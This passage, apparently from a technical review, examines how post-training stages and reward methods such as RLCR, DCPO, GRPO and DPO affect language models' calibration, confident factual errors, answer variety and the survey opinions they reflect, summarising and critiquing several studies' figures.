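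Both RLCR models were less well calibrated on tasks they had not been trained on, where ECE was still above 0.20. When the HotpotQA model gave several incompatible answers to one question, its confidences in them should have added up to at most 100%. This was roughly true on HotpotQA, but the total often exceeded 100% on other tasks. The starting model also mattered. With Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained, ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.23 after RLCR.

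To improve one model's uncertainty analyses, the team gave it SFT on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1 before RLCR on mathematics. Its ECE on other tasks fell to 0.18, but its accuracy on them dropped to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently a habit from its mathematics training. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

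### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that using a single reward for accuracy and calibration makes the two goals conflict. Their proof concerns the gradients, which are the directions of change in the model's parameters that improve each goal fastest. The proof assumes that the model's average confidence on a question exceeds its accuracy, and that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

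Suppose a model answers a question correctly in half of its responses, and states 95% confidence when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 90%, but its accuracy is 50%. Making the right responses more likely raises average confidence, which is already too high. Favouring the less confident responses lowers it, but also makes wrong responses more likely. The gradients for accuracy and calibration therefore conflict.

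This argument is incomplete because the loss in the proof compares average confidence with accuracy, but the derivation treats accuracy as fixed, even though both depend on the same parameters. If the share of right responses rises from 50% to 60%, average confidence rises only from 90% to 91%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 31. A shift towards right responses can never raise average confidence faster than accuracy, because each confidence lies between 0 and 1. When the loss is the squared gap and the derivative includes the change in accuracy, the two gradients agree for an overconfident model.

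The proof also does not describe RLCR's reward, which scores each response separately. At stated confidence c, that reward is 2c higher for a right response than for a wrong one, whereas under plain RLVR the gap is always 1. The squared-error term adds 2c − 1 to the gap, so it strengthens the incentive to be right when the model states more than 50% and weakens it when the model states less. On a hard problem where the model states 10%, the gap is only 0.2. This could slow learning on hard problems, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation can restore much of the lost incentive.

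A more practical objection is that RLCR applies one reward to the entire response. A right answer with 10% confidence gets a reward of 0.19. If the average reward for the group of responses to that question is 0.4, training makes the whole response less likely, including its correct reasoning. Ma and colleagues avoid this with DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation). DCPO calculates one advantage for the reasoning and answer tokens, based only on correctness, and another for the confidence tokens, based on how far the stated confidence is from a target. The target is halfway between the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the accuracy of its group. If three of eight answers are right, the target is 0.69 for the right ones and 0.19 for the wrong ones. Training is steadier because the group's accuracy varies less from sample to sample than a single result does.

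The theorem that supports DCPO assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but the method uses absolute error, which is not one. Suppose 70% of the responses to a question are right and the model cannot distinguish them from the wrong ones. The confidence targets are 85% for right responses and 35% for wrong ones. Stating 85% gives an average error of 15 percentage points, while stating the true 70% gives 21, so the reward favours overconfidence.

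On the five mathematics benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used, DCPO reached an average accuracy of 60.8% with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. The accuracy gap was widest on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, where DCPO scored 41.6% and RLCR 32.8%. The two methods tied at 90.2% on the easier MATH-500. DCPO also kept the accuracy of plain GRPO. The clearest evidence for separation is that removing it from DCPO lowered accuracy to 57.3% and roughly doubled ECE to 0.258.

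These results contradict Damani and colleagues' finding that RLCR matches plain RLVR in accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the comparison, and each introduced a further method. The table gives accuracy on the kind of task each model trained on.

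| Study and task | Plain RLVR | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | not tested |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | not tested |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, code | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
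| Fan and colleagues, code | 58.1% | 55.3% | 57.6% |

The three later studies all trained Qwen3-8B on the same collection of mathematics problems, yet RLCR lost two to four points in two of them and gained one in the third. The loss therefore probably depends on details of the training setup, and a combined reward can avoid it. DCPO stayed within about two points of plain RLVR everywhere, but its advantage in calibration is less consistent. Fan and colleagues, who averaged over three training runs, found a lower ECE for RLCR than for DCPO on both mathematics (0.159 against 0.217) and code (0.075 against 0.153).

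### How GRPO distorts forecasts

A sound reward can still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm changes its effect. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found such a case in tasks with random outcomes. They trained Qwen3-4B to estimate the probability that turning down a gene with CRISPR would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The model stated a whole percentage from 1 to 99, and its reward was the logarithmic score of that forecast against the result of a real experiment. The model only forecasts, so the problem described above, in which a model can choose an answer that is sure to fail, does not arise.

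| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |
| RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |

In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO moved every forecast to 1% if the event's true chance was below 50% and to 99% if it was above 50%. Accuracy did not fall, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast is on, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

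This happens because all the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, half the forecasts are 70% and the other half are 80%, and the reward is the negative squared error. The table shows the advantage of the 80% forecast.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without division | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| With division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

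Without division by the standard deviation, the 80% forecast loses three times as much when the event fails to happen as it gains when the event happens, so the 70% forecast does better on average. Division makes the gain and the loss equal in size. The 80% forecast then does better on average because the event happens more often than not, and training raises the group's forecasts.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) extends the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. It shows that, for large groups, standard GRPO trains the model towards altered probabilities. These are the true probabilities, each divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, 0.7/0.025 = 28 and 0.3/0.075 = 4, so the model is trained towards 28/32, or 87.5%, instead of the true 70%.

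The distortion can also flatten forecasts or move probability from one outcome to another. For a yes-or-no event with a squared-error reward, if a model's forecasts cluster around c, the formula gives target odds equal to the true odds multiplied by c/(1 − c). If the true chance is 70%, training moves forecasts around 50% towards the correct value. It moves forecasts around 70% towards 84%, which is too extreme, and forecasts around 30% towards 50%, which is too flat. In this simple case the flattening is temporary, because the target rises as the forecasts do.

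Ye and colleagues derived the flattening mathematically but did not observe it. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search dated news and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. With division, its forecasts became too extreme under both squared-error and logarithmic rewards. Accuracy stayed about the same, but forecast scores worsened, mostly because of poorer reliability, the part of the Brier score that measures calibration.

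Without division, the same kind of training improved real forecasts. On events from March to May 2026, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score sums the squared errors over all outcomes, and assigning equal probabilities to every outcome would have scored 0.771. When the researchers gave the original and trained models identical sets of articles, the trained model still scored about 0.06 better, so it had become better at both finding evidence and turning it into probabilities.

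This bias cannot explain the near-certainty that followed plain RLVR on HotpotQA, because Damani and colleagues had already removed the division from GRPO. Correcting the near-certainty requires a reward for accurate confidence, while correcting the bias requires an algorithm that preserves that reward's scale.

### Later methods and their remaining failures

Even with a suitable reward, a model can only learn from the confidence levels it tries. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three post-trained models, including Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%. Because updates scale with probability, training hardly changes how often a model states levels it almost never uses. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B still stated only a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath, a set of hard quantitative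 problems, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The researchers assign each response a confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result, much like DCPO's target. They balance the training set so that low, middle and high values appear equally often. They train the model on the assigned confidence of every response but on the reasoning of only the correct ones, so it can learn to state lower confidence in wrong answers without learning to produce them.

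| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | General questions: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.3%, 0.145, 0.824 | 44.0%, 0.312, 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2%, 0.086, 0.863 | 45.7%, 0.182, 0.713 |
| DCPO | 64.7%, 0.122, 0.782 | 44.0%, 0.324, 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8%, 0.104, 0.851 | 44.8%, 0.173, 0.728 |

All these models were trained only on mathematics. On general questions, CalibSFT removed nearly half of the calibration error, but stated confidence still differed from accuracy by 17 or 18 points on average. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.255 on those questions and a lower AUROC than the untrained model, so part of the improvement came from the later reward.

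Fan and colleagues attribute the bunching to having the model write its confidence as text. A written number is a random draw from the numbers the model might have written, and the reward scores only the number drawn. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and reads the confidence from their relative probability. This confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly to reduce its squared error. CREDO uses DCPO's mixed target, but squared error removes the incentive to exaggerate. In the earlier example with targets of 0.85 and 0.35, the best report is their weighted average, 0.70.

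One comparison supports the diagnosis. For the plain RLVR model, the researchers replaced the written confidence with the average of the values the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. On mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining, while ECE hardly changed. The averages therefore separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than the written numbers did, but they were still miscalibrated.

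CREDO's finer scale is useful for deciding which answers to withhold. On mathematics it had 372 possible cut-offs, against 22 for DCPO and 15 for RLCR. In the most confident half of each method's answers, 98.6% of CREDO's were right, compared with 95.8% of DCPO's and 95.2% of RLCR's. On code, CREDO's figure was only 88.5%. When models trained on code answered mathematics questions, CREDO's ECE was 0.117, lower than RLCR's 0.170 but still well above zero. CREDO also needs software that can read the two tokens' probabilities, so it does not by itself improve the confidence a chat model expresses in its text.

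Training may be able to improve a model's self-assessment without rewarding calibration. In *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the model predicts whether each of its attempts will succeed before the checker scores it. Training then gives extra weight to attempts where the prediction was wrong, typically counting them twice. By the end of training on science questions, 21% to 25% of the attempts the model expected to succeed failed, depending on the extra weight, compared with 34% without the method.

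Part of this gain does not depend on the predictions. Giving extra weight to failed attempts, whatever the model had predicted, also brought the rate on science questions down to 25%. On tasks that required software tools, the rate was 41% without the method and 34% to 38% with it, but giving extra weight to randomly chosen attempts also lowered it to 36%.

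## What changes in one model at each training stage

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained a model with one reward and compared it with its starting point. Open model families such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 include a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from every training stage, so researchers can put the same questions to each one and see at which stage confidence, factual accuracy or variety changed.

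This method shows the stage at which a change appears without fully explaining the change. The order is always SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, so a drop after DPO shows what DPO did to a model that had already been through one particular SFT stage. The stages also use different data in very different amounts. Tülu 3 had far fewer prompts for RLVR than for SFT, so a small change in the last stage may only mean that the stage was short. All the sequences below use DPO, so they are weak evidence about full RLHF with a separate reward model. A cleaner test would compare two copies of the same SFT checkpoint, one trained with DPO and the other with RLVR. The OLMo 3 team did this for benchmark scores, but the studies below followed the released sequences.

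### Confident errors in Tülu 3

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 short factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA to the four checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B. The model always chose the most likely next token, and the researchers measured its confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The table counts answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, as a share of all questions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

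| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 96% |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 92% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 88% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 87% |

Post-training increased the share of questions the model was confident about from 7% to 28%. Most of the additional confident answers were right, but confident errors became almost 14 times as common, while confident right answers became almost four times as common. By subtraction, the share of right answers in the net increase in confident answers fell from about 88% at SFT to 83% at DPO and 76% at RLVR.

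The RLVR stage rewarded correct answers in mathematics and following instructions with testable constraints, but not trivia answers. It still added 231 confident errors on trivia, compared with 195 from SFT and 363 from DPO. Training with a correctness reward can therefore raise a model's confidence on questions outside the rewarded tasks.

The 0.95 cut-off applies to the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so an answer exactly at the cut-off has a joint probability of only about 0.86. A well-calibrated model could therefore be right somewhat less than 95% of the time above the cut-off. The final model was right on 87% of these answers, but many of them must have had joint probabilities higher than 0.86. It was probably overconfident, though by less than a comparison with 95% suggests.

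Huang and colleagues also measured the entropy of the model's probability distribution over the first token of the answer. It fell from 3.63 in the base model to 2.82 after SFT, 2.15 after DPO and 1.94 after RLVR. These values correspond to a choice among about 38, 17, 9 and 7 equally likely tokens. Some of the fall at SFT may come from learning the expected format, since a base model can also spread probability across different ways of starting the answer, such as a name, an article or a full sentence.

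A second sequence shows that answer length can distort this measure. Zephyr is a chat model built from Mistral-7B with SFT and DPO but no RLVR. Its confident errors fell from 0.84% of questions to 0.06% after SFT, then rose to 2.99% after DPO. The fall is misleading because the SFT model answered in sentences of about ten tokens, and the less predictable words pulled the average probability below 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.80, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (6.62% against 6.02%). The DPO model's answers were even longer, so the Tülu 3 sequence, where answers were short throughout, is better evidence.

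Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of DPO by varying only how long it lasted. They trained an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B on preference data for up to ten passes. The model made 1,630 confident errors after one pass and 2,409 after eight, while its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. They attribute the rise in errors to DPO's objective, which always rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers. When they stopped rewarding the gap beyond a ceiling, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%. The ceiling made little difference after one pass (1,591 errors against 1,630), so it mainly helps when training is prolonged. In Qwen3-8B, DPO did not widen the gap in this way, and the ceiling had almost no effect.

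### Finished models and the effect of the prompt

The same team compared five base models with their finished, instruction-tuned versions. These comparisons combine the effects of all the training stages, and the finished models have mixed training histories. The shares are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, finished | Confident answers that are right, base | Confident answers that are right, finished |
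|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

Two annotators checked 500 of the finished models' confident errors and judged 493 to be real factual errors, so faulty answer matching explains very few of them. Sampling again did not reveal most of these errors. At a temperature of 0.7, the finished Mistral model repeated the same wrong name 68% of the time. Among answers above the cut-off, agreement across ten samples distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B, where 0.5 is chance. The answer's own probability did better, at 0.66 and 0.72.

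Part of the increase comes from the chat format in which finished models normally receive questions, with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Huang and colleagues repeated the test without this format. The last column shows how much of the increase over the base model remained.

| Model | Base | Finished, chat format | Finished, plain question | Increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
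| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

Their counts do not support their conclusion that changes to the model's weights account for most of the increase. For two of the three models, most of the increase disappeared when the chat format was removed. The plain prompt also lacked the instruction and the two example answers that the base model had received, so the remaining increase may not come entirely from the weights. The prompt is less likely to explain the later steps in the Tülu 3 sequence, because the SFT, DPO and RLVR versions share a chat format.

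The paper's tables are also inconsistent. The Llama 3.1 8B base model makes 38 confident errors in the main comparison, 23 in a breakdown by question set and 63 in the Tülu 3 sequence. The finished Qwen3-8B makes 1,768 in one table and 924 in another. Llama 3.1's accuracy falls from 55% to 46% after post-training in the main comparison, but the breakdown implies a rise from about 39% to 51%. Different prompts might account for some of these discrepancies.

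The disagreement matters because a model that gets more questions wrong has more chances to be confidently wrong. But in both tables, Llama 3.1's confident errors increase greatly and the share of its confident answers that are right falls, from 97% to 89% in one and from almost 100% to 94% in the other. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size. The same caution applies to the Tülu 3 sequence, though its percentages do match its counts.

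### Factual claims in OLMo 3

A model can become more confident without making more false statements. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct after each training stage. They asked it for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages, and for descriptions of the 500 people, places and other subjects in WildHalu, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. Language models split each response into claims and checked them against retrieved evidence.

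| Stage | Biographies refused | Biography claims supported | WildHalu subjects refused | WildHalu claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 30.7% | 7 | 77.9% |
| DPO | 200 | 45.7% | 25 | 76.6% |
| RLVR | 229 | 51.8% | 29 | 78.5% |

On biographies, factual support improved after both later stages, although by the end the model refused nearly half the requests. The number of supported claims still rose slightly overall, from 4,638 after SFT to 4,860 after RLVR, while the number of unsupported claims, calculated from the percentages, fell from about 10,500 to 4,500. These counts suggest that the model did not become more accurate only by making fewer claims. Because it refused hundreds of requests without losing supported claims overall, it probably refused mainly those about people on whom it had little information.

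The study's headline score exaggerates the improvement because it counts every refusal as fully supported. Biographies rose from 34.7% to 72.4% on that score, but when refusals are excluded, the average biography went from about 34% supported to 49%.

On WildHalu the stages made little difference. Support dipped after DPO and ended only 0.6 points above its level after SFT.

These results are compatible with the rise in confident errors in Tülu 3, because a model can learn to decline more requests and still become more certain of the answers it gives. Tülu 3 seems to have done both, since it also abstained more often after DPO. But the two studies are hard to compare directly. Huang and colleagues required a reply with only a name and measured how probable that name was, while Becker and colleagues allowed refusals and did not measure probabilities. The studies also used different models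 and tasks, and neither measured both refusal and certainty in the same responses.

Becker and colleagues also showed that the effect of SFT depends on what the base model has already learned. They trained the OLMo 3 base model on 3,468 examples from the OpenAssistant collection, once as written and once after removing claims that the base model could not recall. To identify these claims, they had another model generate five questions about each claim and had the base model answer each question twice. They kept a claim if at least two questions got a matching answer and no more than two got a contradictory one.

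With this change, support on WildHalu rose from 77.9% to 82.7%, higher than after any of the official stages. Support on biographies rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, and refusals rose from 3 to 120. Some of the new refusals could have come from the training data, where examples with too little left were replaced with refusals.

A further test with Qwen3 4B therefore kept the number of refusals in the training data at 302 and varied only the share of claims in the other examples that the model already knew. The model later refused 214 of the 500 biographies when it had known all of those claims, but only 4 when it had known none. Training on unfamiliar facts evidently taught it to answer whether or not it knew. A model's tendency to guess can therefore come from SFT, before either kind of reward has any effect.

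### Variety in OLMo 3 and OLMo 2

Early researchers blamed RLHF for making answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues summarise the best-known study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023), as finding that RLHF reduced the variety of answers both to a single prompt and across prompts. In their own work on OLMo 3, they test whether most of the variety disappears at the preference stage.

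The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt from 13 models with 7 billion parameters each, on 15 tasks that included summaries, mathematics, code and stories. They used a text-comparison model to turn each response into a vector representing its meaning, and measured variety as the average distance between the vectors. For the Think models, they removed the chain of thought and compared only the final answers. The table shows the change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's variety set at 100%.

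| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, average of six models | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both of the usual recipes, SFT reduces variety the most. DPO reduced it much more in Instruct than in Think, probably because the Think model had little variety left. The same method can therefore have very different effects depending on the training that came before it, so these figures are not fixed effects of SFT, DPO or RLVR.

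The figure of −38 for Instruct combines a larger loss with a partial recovery. Instruct starts from the Think model as it stood after SFT, when it had kept only 38% of the base model's variety. Further SFT on data from a wider range of sources raised this to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the first loss to the narrow choice of teachers, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, and no experiment varied only the number of teachers.

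The responses became more alike in meaning but not necessarily in wording. On a story-writing task, variety in wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Quality improved as the stories narrowed, with a judge model preferring Think's stories to the base model's 97% of the time. On PRISM, whose prompts include contested topics, Think lost 78% of the variety in meaning. Some of its responses to the same prompt still contradicted one another, so more similar text does not prove that the model had settled on a single view.

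When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 points, but the answers were about as similar to one another as before. The loss of variety was therefore a lasting effect of training and did not depend on the model reasoning before each answer.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) found a similar order in OLMo 2 7B, using a different measure. A separate base model reads ten responses to the same prompt one after another. If they are alike, the first nine make the tenth easy to predict. The score is the remaining surprise per byte, multiplied by a term that lowers the score of incoherent text.

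| Stage | 150 general prompts | 39 prompts chosen to allow varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for about three-quarters of the total fall on the general prompts and nearly two-thirds on the others, while RLVR accounts for 5% or less. Khoriaty and colleagues describe the drop at DPO as statistically significant on both sets, but their table gives a p-value of 1.0 for the general prompts. This is probably a misprint, because the same row shows a sizeable effect across 150 prompts.

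Both model families used DPO instead of RLHF, so their results don't refute the earlier finding about RLHF. But in both, most of the loss occurred before preference training began.

### Variety lost with the wrong answers

Some loss of variety is desirable because it comes from giving fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated their measurement on six tasks with checkable answers, using only the correct responses.

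The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The last column is the narrowing among correct responses divided by the narrowing among all responses, which estimates how much of the narrowing is not due to the removal of errors.

| Task | All responses, base to Instruct | Right responses only, base to Instruct | Narrowing that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
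| MATH, algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval, testable instructions | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP, short programs | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval, programming | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, almost all the lost variety was among programs that did not work. On IFEval, where many different texts can satisfy the same instruction, almost none of the loss came from removing errors. Karouzos and colleagues give broadly similar shares for most tasks, but their figure of 38% for MBPP does not match the detailed results. The comparison is also slightly uneven because it can only include problems with at least two right responses, and the base model had fewer of those.

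This narrowing limits how much we can learn about a model's confidence from repeated sampling. On GSM8K, voting (taking the most common of 16 answers) raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. Think was right 93% of the time on a single attempt, and voting added only 0.4 points because its samples nearly always agreed. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered the accuracy of both models because their samples tended to agree on a misconception.

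### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

RL-Zero's 93% is only weak evidence that RLVR by itself preserves variety, because a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety anyway. Most of the RL-Zero models had not improved much. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

The kind of reward also affected how much variety the model kept. The version trained to follow testable instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and one trained on code kept 88%.

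The clearest exception to the small gains is a version trained longer on code, whose success rate on HumanEval rose from the base model's 1.6% to 66.5%. Variety among all its programs rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439, but variety among the programs that worked fell from 0.123 to 0.071. The 0.123 is uncertain because the base model wrote few working programs. Still, when RLVR improved a model substantially, the right answers seem to have become more alike, as one would expect if training reinforces the solutions the model already samples most often.

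### Does RLVR teach anything new?

The same narrowing is central to a dispute about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues (2025) raised the question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to Chen and colleagues, Yue's team found that RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. They concluded that RLVR does not extend a model's reasoning beyond what the base model can do.

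Chen and colleagues reply that a falling total can conceal new abilities. If a model learns to solve 10 new problems but can no longer solve 20 others, its total still falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve a noticeable share of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Wu and colleagues had already found the same pattern in another model.

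These counts need some caution because chance also affects which problems appear solvable. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Such a problem may look unsolvable in one round of sampling and solvable in the next, without any training in between.

Standard RLVR does little to raise the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts, because most of its updates go to problems that the model can already solve given enough attempts. The room for improvement is in the hardest problems. If the success rate per attempt on one of these problems rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts rises from 23% to 40%. But the model almost never gets such a problem right in a training group of eight attempts, so RLVR rarely has a correct answer to reinforce.

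Chen and colleagues found that restricting updates to unsolved problems helped, so they designed a method that estimates how much each problem could still add to the number the model can solve, and concentrates training on the problems that could add the most. On two difficult benchmarks, the method improved the average result over the base model across the range from one attempt to many, while standard RLVR methods did worse than the base model when allowed many attempts. Training on checkable answers therefore doesn't have to cause the decline that Yue and colleagues observed.

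In the OLMo 3 results, with 16 attempts per problem, the base model solved 14% of HumanEval and the RL-Zero model with longer training on code solved 90%. On MBPP, which also asks for short programs, the base model solved 54% and the RL-Zero model 53%. The base model could evidently write working programs already, so much of the gain on HumanEval may come from learning to present code in a form that the test accepts, rather than from a new ability. Sixteen attempts are also too few to test a claim about hundreds of attempts.

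## Whose opinions models express after preference training

When a model's answers to a disputed question with no right answer become less varied, they also move closer to some people's views than to others'. Since 2023, researchers have compared models' answers with opinion surveys to find out whose views those are, but they do not all define good representation the same way.

### Three meanings of pluralism

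*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to represent varied opinion. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public considers acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when asked to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

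A model can meet one of these definitions and fail the others. The Pew Research Center asked Americans what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports that 53.8% said a top priority, 34.0% important but not top, 8.2% a lower priority, and 3.9% that it should not be done. Suppose one model picks a single answer at random each time, in these proportions. It matches the population, but each user hears only one view. A second model sets out all four positions in every reply, but doesn't reflect how many people hold each one. A third always answers "a top priority" unless the user requests another position, which it then argues faithfully, so it is steerable but fails the other two definitions.

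The definitions also leave choices to the developer, who must decide whether 3.9% support makes a view reasonable, which perspectives users may request, and which population the model should match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends stating separately how a model should respond to disagreement and whose judgements define success.

### One reward model for raters who disagree

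A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, regardless of who is asking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the data leave out something that affects raters' choices, such as who the raters are. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

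In their example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions, and 80% of the students who give feedback come from high-income families. These students would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The other 20% need the grant to afford college. The table gives illustrative values for how much each group benefits.

| The chatbot mentions | Benefit, high-income (80%) | Benefit, low-income (20%) | Average benefit | Share who prefer it |
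|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Something else | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

Mentioning the grant does more good on average, but raters prefer the alternative in four comparisons out of five. The reward model therefore scores mentioning the grant ln 4, or about 1.39, below the alternative, and training under a weak KL penalty then exaggerates the preference for the alternative, as it does with a 60/40 preference. Raising the low-income benefit from 10 to 1,000 would not change the scores, because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

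With two answers, Borda count is the same as majority rule, but with three the two rules can pick different winners. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% support against each of the other answers, so its average support is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most raters prefer A. Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the majority falsely ranked B last, its average would drop to 40% and A would win.

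A shared score can still work well, for example when raters differ only through random noise that affects every answer in the same way. The ranking then generally matches the average benefit. Ignoring the strength of preferences can also be an advantage, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### The first comparisons with opinion surveys

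In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. They compared the probability a model gave to each answer letter with the share of people who chose that answer, overall and in 60 demographic groups. Their agreement score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for the order of the options. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that is certain of the next option down scores 0.67, and one that is certain of "not at all" scores 0.

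Each of the 60 groups was closer in opinion to the general population than any of the models was. The base models came closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics, while OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The table compares the base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
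|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

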